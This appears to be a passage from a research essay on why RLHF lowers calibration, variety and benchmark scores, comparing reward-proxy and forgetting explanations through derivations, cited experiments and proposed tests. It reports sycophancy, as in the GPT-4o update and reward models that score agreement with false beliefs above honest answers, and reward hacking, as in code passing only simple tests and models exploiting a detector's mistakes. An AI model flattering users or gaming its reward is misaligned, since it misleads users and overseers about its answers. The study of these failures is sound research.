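Preference training can also make a model overconfident and its responses less varied. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the pre-trained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy and post-training made the match much worse. Hu and colleagues' calibration results for Gemma 3 fit this pattern. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF made outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, but generalised better to unfamiliar prompts.

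These comparisons don't test whether the reward favoured the losses, but the training objective gives a reason to expect it. Suppose a model gives answer A a 70 percent probability and answer B 30 percent, and A is right on 70 percent of such questions. If A's reward is higher by β, the best policy gives A a probability of 86 percent. If the gap is three times β, the probability is 98 percent. A was already the model's first choice, so the model's accuracy stays at 70 percent while its confidence rises.

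Variety falls for the same reason. The average reward is highest when the model always gives its top-scoring response, and only the KL penalty counteracts this. The loss can happen even if the reward model scores every response correctly, because it scores them one at a time, and calibration and variety are properties of many responses taken together.

However, the objective doesn't explain every loss of variety. If ten stories earn the same reward, the best policy keeps them in their original proportions. A model that drops nine of them has lost variety without gaining reward, perhaps through chance in sampling or damage to its weights. Measuring variety among equally rewarded responses would separate this loss from the kind the objective favours.

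### Harm without a benchmark regression

When the reward favours the loss of a quality, that loss can do harm without lowering any benchmark score. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, too, a benchmark of correct answers would have shown almost no change.

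These cases support the Goodhart worry better than drops in reading or translation scores do, because optimization increased something that the reward overrated. In the experiments with best-of-n sampling, this happened without any change to the model's weights. The best evidence so far comes from models that agree with false beliefs or write programs that pass only simple tests.

Reward models demonstrably give some sycophantic answers higher scores than honest ones. The InstructGPT results include no similar evidence that worse French translation or reading comprehension earned the model more reward on customers' prompts, so it doesn't follow that InstructGPT lost its translation ability in the same way.

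The remedies differ as well. Replay can restore translation because the reward has no stake in bad translations, but a reward that favors agreement keeps pushing the model back toward it. Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward itself by subtracting a penalty whenever the model agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,A(x,y)$$

For prompts that contain a false belief, A is 1 if the response agrees with it and 0 otherwise, and λ is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before training. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained policy that prevents the rise, but they haven't yet tested it in training. The method also needs an automatic detector of agreement, and agreement can be hard to tell apart from neutrality. They acknowledge that a model optimized against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

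## Experiments that would tell the two explanations apart

Researchers could test whether reward and an ability conflict by measuring how the two vary together across a model's answers, and by changing one part of the training at a time.

### Predicting a loss from the starting model

Recall that the best policy under the RLHF objective is the starting model reweighted by exp(r/β). Write λ for 1/β and π_λ for this policy, so that λ = 0 gives the starting model and a larger λ means a weaker KL penalty. As λ grows, each response's probability changes at the rate

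$$\frac{d\pi_\lambda}{d\lambda}=\pi_\lambda\,\big(r-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]\big)$$

so responses with above-average reward become more common and the rest become rarer. Let q be any quality of a response, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying both sides by q and adding up over all responses gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[q]=\mathbb{E}_\lambda[q\,r]-\mathbb{E}_\lambda[q]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q,r)$$

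Average quality therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and reward. It rises if better responses tend to earn more reward and falls if they tend to earn less.

Suppose a model gives three responses equally often, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and qualities of 1, 1 and 0. The average quality is 2/3, the average reward is 1, and the average of their product is 1/3, so the covariance is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. At λ = 1, the average quality has fallen from 0.67 to 0.33 because the model now gives the bad response two thirds of the time, even though it hasn't lost any skill.

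A researcher could estimate this covariance before any training by sampling many answers to each benchmark question and scoring them for reward and correctness. The covariance has to be calculated separately for each question, because a reward model may give low scores to every answer on hard questions, where most answers are wrong. Pooling the questions would then produce a positive covariance even if the reward model scored wrong answers higher than correct ones within each question.

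The covariance can also change sign during optimization. If the qualities in the example are 0, 1 and 0.3, the covariance starts at +0.1. The average quality rises from 0.43 to 0.46 at λ = 0.5, then falls to 0.38 at λ = 2, much as the gold score does in over-optimization. A positive covariance on the starting model is therefore evidence only about the early part of training.

### Prompts that training never samples

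The formula applies to prompts whose answers the reward model scores. Both the reward and the KL penalty are averages over training prompts, which for InstructGPT included almost no requests to translate French. If training could adjust a model's responses to each prompt independently, changing its answers to prompts outside the training set would therefore have no effect on the exact objective.

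*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without a KL penalty the objective does not refer to the starting model, "opening the door to catastrophic forgetting." On a prompt that training never samples, the objective does not refer to the starting model at any penalty strength.

Any drop in performance on unsampled prompts must therefore come through the weights they share with sampled prompts. Since the reward model never scores translations, this rules out the simplest version of the proxy explanation, in which it gives bad translations higher scores than good ones. But training for reward could still change the shared weights in ways that make translation worse, and a rewarded habit such as writing full sentences could spread to other prompts.

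The argument is weaker for InstructGPT's reading scores than for its translation scores, because customers did send some questions about passages of text.

### Selecting answers without changing weights

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights, so any loss it causes can't come from forgetting. If the reward favors worse answers to benchmark questions, accuracy should fall as n grows. If the losses from RLHF are purely accidental damage from training, best-of-n sampling shouldn't reproduce them.

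Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ran this experiment on mathematics and chemistry questions. They sampled about 20,000 responses to each question, repeatedly drew 8,192 at random, and kept the highest-reward response from each draw. The table shows the results on about 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each figure is the percentage change from the model's ordinary accuracy, so +10 would take an accuracy of 50 percent to 55.

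| Model | OASST reward | Gemma-RM reward | Llama-RM reward | ArmoRM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +1.2 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +11.5 | +27.4 | +30.5 |

OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, lowered the accuracy of every language model, so a benchmark score can fall because the reward model scores wrong answers above right ones. But the other three reward models raised accuracy, so optimizing a learned reward doesn't generally lower arithmetic accuracy. On one problem that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ArmoRM scored at least one right answer above every wrong one, so with enough samples it would always pick a right answer.

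OASST was also somewhat useful. Accuracy rose with n before it fell, and with a more cautious selection method designed by Huang and colleagues, Mistral gained 4 percent instead of losing 12 percent.

They didn't test reading comprehension or translation. A direct test of the InstructGPT losses would use a reward model trained on customers' prompts to select among the starting model's answers to SQuADv2 questions and among its translations from French, and check whether selection made them worse. Worse translations would only show what the reward model favors when it scores translations, which it rarely did during training. A fall in reading comprehension would be more informative.

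Answer format is the main confound, because a reward model that gives full sentences higher scores could lower F1 even if every answer were correct. GSM8K is less affected because its grader checks only the final number. A test on SQuADv2 would need a grader that accepts correct answers however they are worded.

The amount of optimization also matters. With 8,192 samples, best-of-n reaches a KL divergence of only about 8 from the starting model, and a long RLHF run may go further. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that matches the formula more closely. It picks a response at random, with probabilities that favor higher rewards, instead of always keeping the top one. As n grows, its output distribution approaches the ideal policy π_λ, again without any change to the weights.

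Researchers could compare that policy with a model trained at the same λ. Any extra loss in the trained model would have to come from changes to the weights or from imperfect optimization. This works only for moderate values of λ. Huang and colleagues point out that the number of samples needed to simulate π_λ with a standard sampling method grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by β. If that ratio is 10, each prompt needs around 22,000 samples.

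### Training on an irrelevant reward

Another experiment would keep the training algorithm but replace the reward with a random or irrelevant one. If the regression depends on how far the model moves, an irrelevant reward should cause about as much regression as a human-preference reward at the same KL divergence. If the regression occurs because it helps raise the preference reward, most of it should disappear with the irrelevant reward.

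The distance has to match because KL divergence predicted forgetting well in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. They also fine-tuned a model, with no reward, on text from a finished reinforcement learning run and got the same trade-off between accuracy on the new task and forgetting. This supports their view that forgetting depends on the final model, not on the training algorithm. A defender of the proxy explanation could reply that the text already reflects the reward.

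Random rewards are not a fully neutral control, because training on them can raise benchmark scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

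One reason for the gain is that training made the Qwen model write Python code more often. Before training, about 65 percent of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9 percent of the time, against 28 percent for the others. After training on a spurious reward, about 90 percent or more contained code. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, going from 65 to 90 percent would have raised overall accuracy by only about 8 points, so writing code more often explains only part of the gain.

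The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping as the explanation. Clipping limits how far one update can change a response's probability, and it can favor responses the model already finds likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's responses are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, adds two other possible causes: Qwen may have seen the test questions during pretraining, or stronger models may be harmed less when wrong answers are rewarded by chance. It concludes that the question is open.

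The starting model matters even when the training data are identical. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more selective data. They trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the responses came from the earlier version, it gained an average of 0.6 points on arithmetic problems and the later version gained 4.5. When the responses came from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively.

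In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instructions to solve a mathematics problem and mark the final answer. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23 percent. Part of the gain may therefore have come from learning to lay out an answer as instructed.

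These experiments tested models only on the subject they were trained on, so they don't show how random rewards affect unrelated abilities. An experiment on forgetting would need several starting models, many repeated runs, and tests outside the training task.

It would also be better to use a fixed but irrelevant reward than coin tosses. Suppose the reward R is random and b is its average. The expected update is then

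$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[R-b]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

Rewards set by coin toss push the model in no consistent direction, apart from effects such as clipping. Reaching the KL divergence of a normal RLHF run with such rewards might require an unusually high learning rate, which could itself damage the model. Rewarding words that begin with a vowel would give training a consistent direction and have little to do with translation.

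*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards* comes closer to testing unrelated abilities. In that study, Sungdong Kim and Minjoon Seo used PPO to train the same model on different rewards, then tested it on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with short instructions. The model scored 34.9 before PPO, 28.8 and 17.3 after PPO with two learned reward models, and 7.4 after PPO with a reward for length alone.

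The choice of reward clearly mattered, but Kim and Seo didn't match the KL divergences, so the length reward may just have moved the model further. The metric also compares wording with a reference answer, as F1 does, so rewarding length could ruin the score of a model that can still answer every question correctly.

### Bringing the ability back

If a different prompt, a few examples or brief retraining restores an ability, training had hidden it rather than erased it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call this spurious forgetting. They argue that performance often falls because the model no longer applies its knowledge to the task, and they found that the first steps of new training can cause this. Keeping the network's lower layers fixed substantially reduced the drops in performance.

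*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) locates the problem in the first few tokens of the answer. On this account, retraining only the output layers can be enough to reverse it. This explanation would fit a model that starts its answer with a polite sentence when the test expects a number.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a network on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, until it recalled all the facts. They then trained it only on new people, whose answers overlapped with group B's but not with group A's. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered, and then declined slowly. The network never saw group A again, so the knowledge that came back must have survived the collapse.

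Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified network. All the facts share some structure, so learning about new people shifts the network's internal representation of everyone in the same direction. Because the new answers lie in one part of the vocabulary, the shift favors that part.

Suppose the network gives the right answer to an old question a score of 5, its closest rival in the same part of the vocabulary a 3, and the best answer in the other part a 2. If the shift adds 4 to every answer in the other part, a wrong answer wins by 6 to 5. The right answer still beats its old rival, so the fact remains in the network. Once the network has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes, and training reverses most of it. But smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the lasting decline.

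Palit and colleagues also cite Kotha and colleagues (2024), who restored lost capabilities by changing the prompt. In the InstructGPT tests, solved examples restored the supervised model's performance on DROP but not the plain PPO model's performance on SQuADv2. Solved examples are only one way to bring out an ability, so the SQuADv2 loss could still have been reversible.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by measuring the reward after a little retraining brings translation back. Recovery alone isn't enough, because accidental damage and a reward that favors some other behavior can both hide an ability. If the reward on customers' prompts stays high after the recovery, the model didn't need to lose translation to earn it. The proxy explanation predicts that the reward will fall. The biography experiments had no reward, so they can't provide this measurement.

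Retraining has a confound too, because it can teach the model an ability it had lost. Researchers could retrain the model on some of the old facts and test it on others. If it also recovers the facts it wasn't retrained on, it had kept them. For skills such as translation, researchers could check whether the model relearns the skill much faster than a similar model that never had it.

### Adding the lost ability to the reward

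The most direct test of a trade-off is to reward the lost ability and see what happens to the original reward. Suppose the new reward is r + μq, where μ sets the weight of the ability. By the same derivation as before, the average of the original reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,q)$$

If good answers tend to earn less of the original reward, that reward has to fall. If the two rewards apply to separate prompts, as with customers' stories and French translations, the formula predicts no change, so any fall would come from competition within the network or from poor optimization.

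In the three-response example, adding quality to the reward with μ = 1 raises the average quality from 0.33 to 0.58 and lowers the original reward from 1.58 to 1.27. But the policy also stays closer to its starting point, with a KL divergence of 0.08 instead of 0.27. If λ increases until the divergence is 0.27 again, the average quality is 0.52 and the original reward is 1.44. More than half of the drop in the original reward came from the policy moving less, so this experiment also has to compare policies at the same KL divergence.

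Kim and Seo ran a version of this experiment in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*. One of their rewards favored long, relevant answers without much repetition. Training on it raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 23.2 to 41.5 percent but lowered its SuperNI score from 34.9 to 22.6. They then changed the reward for questions with a definite answer, replacing length and relevance to the question with similarity to a reference answer. The SuperNI score returned to 34.9, and the win rate fell to 37.2 percent.

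The repair therefore recovered the whole loss and kept about three quarters of the gain in win rate. The drop in win rate could reflect a real trade-off, but the new reward also stopped favoring longer answers on some questions, and the GPT-4 judge that determines the win rate tends to rate long answers higher. The similarity reward may also have restored the SuperNI score mainly by training the model to answer in the expected form.

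A control run suggests that much of the benchmark regression depends on how the reward is designed. When Kim and Seo assigned the two kinds of reward to questions at random, the win rate was 34.8 percent and the SuperNI score was 28.4. Matching the reward to the kind of question improved both, so at least some of the apparent conflict between the two measures was avoidable.

### Training for much longer

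In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an efficient optimizer reduces an omitted quality only to increase the proxy. If RLHF works this way, an ability should stop falling once the reward stops rising. Accidental damage isn't tied to the reward, so it may level off as the updates get smaller or continue for as long as the weights keep changing.

Researchers would need to plot ability against both reward and training time, because knowing whether the loss of ability levels off isn't enough to tell the explanations apart. If ability keeps declining after the reward plateaus, that would favor forgetting.

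In the InstructGPT run with doubled training, reading scores kept falling even though the extra training brought no benefit. This result is consistent with forgetting, but it comes from one small model with pretraining text mixed into its training. The slow decline in Palit and colleagues' experiments shows that a model can keep losing old knowledge over long training even when that training uses no reward.

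Shen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that long training can damage abilities without omitting them from the reward. They split a model's overall improvement into two parts:

$$\text{net gain}=\text{gain at each problem's best point}-\text{loss since that point}$$

When Qwen2.5-3B was fine-tuned on successful mathematics answers in the order that reinforcement learning had produced them, it gained 15.6 points at one time or another but lost 7.9 of them, about half. The original reinforcement learning rewarded exactly these correct answers, so an incomplete reward can't explain the loss.

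The likely cause is that problems the model has mastered stop providing a training signal, and updates for other problems can gradually undo the skill. If the model later stops producing correct answers altogether, training has none to reinforce and the skill may not recover. Mixing earlier successes back into the ordered fine-tuning reduced the losses in all six of Shen and colleagues' settings, by 0.8 to 6.9 points. A long run would still need to include tests of unrelated abilities.

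Learning-rate schedules can mislead because many runs lower the learning rate toward zero, which makes any decline in benchmark scores level off whatever its cause. Answers may also keep getting longer throughout the run, which would keep lowering F1 and BLEU scores without any loss of ability.

### Predictions and results

| Experiment | Proxy explanation predicts | Forgetting explanation predicts | Results so far |
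|---|---|---|---|
| Select answers by best-of-n sampling | Ability falls if the reward favors worse answers | No loss, because the weights don't change | School mathematics fell with one reward model and rose with three (Huang and colleagues) |
| Train on an irrelevant reward to the same KL divergence | Much smaller loss | Similar loss | Random rewards helped some models at mathematics and not others (Shao and colleagues); these results don't cover unrelated abilities |
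| Restore the ability by prompting or brief retraining | The reward falls when the ability returns | The ability can return while the reward stays high | Hidden facts returned in a network trained without a reward (Palit and colleagues) |
| Add the ability to the reward | The original reward must fall, even at the same KL divergence | The original reward barely changes | SuperNI recovered fully and the win rate fell by 4.3 points, without matched KL divergences (*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*) |
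| Train for much longer | The ability stops falling when the reward stops rising | The ability may keep falling after the reward levels off | Models lost skills that the reward covered (Shen and colleagues); this result doesn't cover unrelated abilities |
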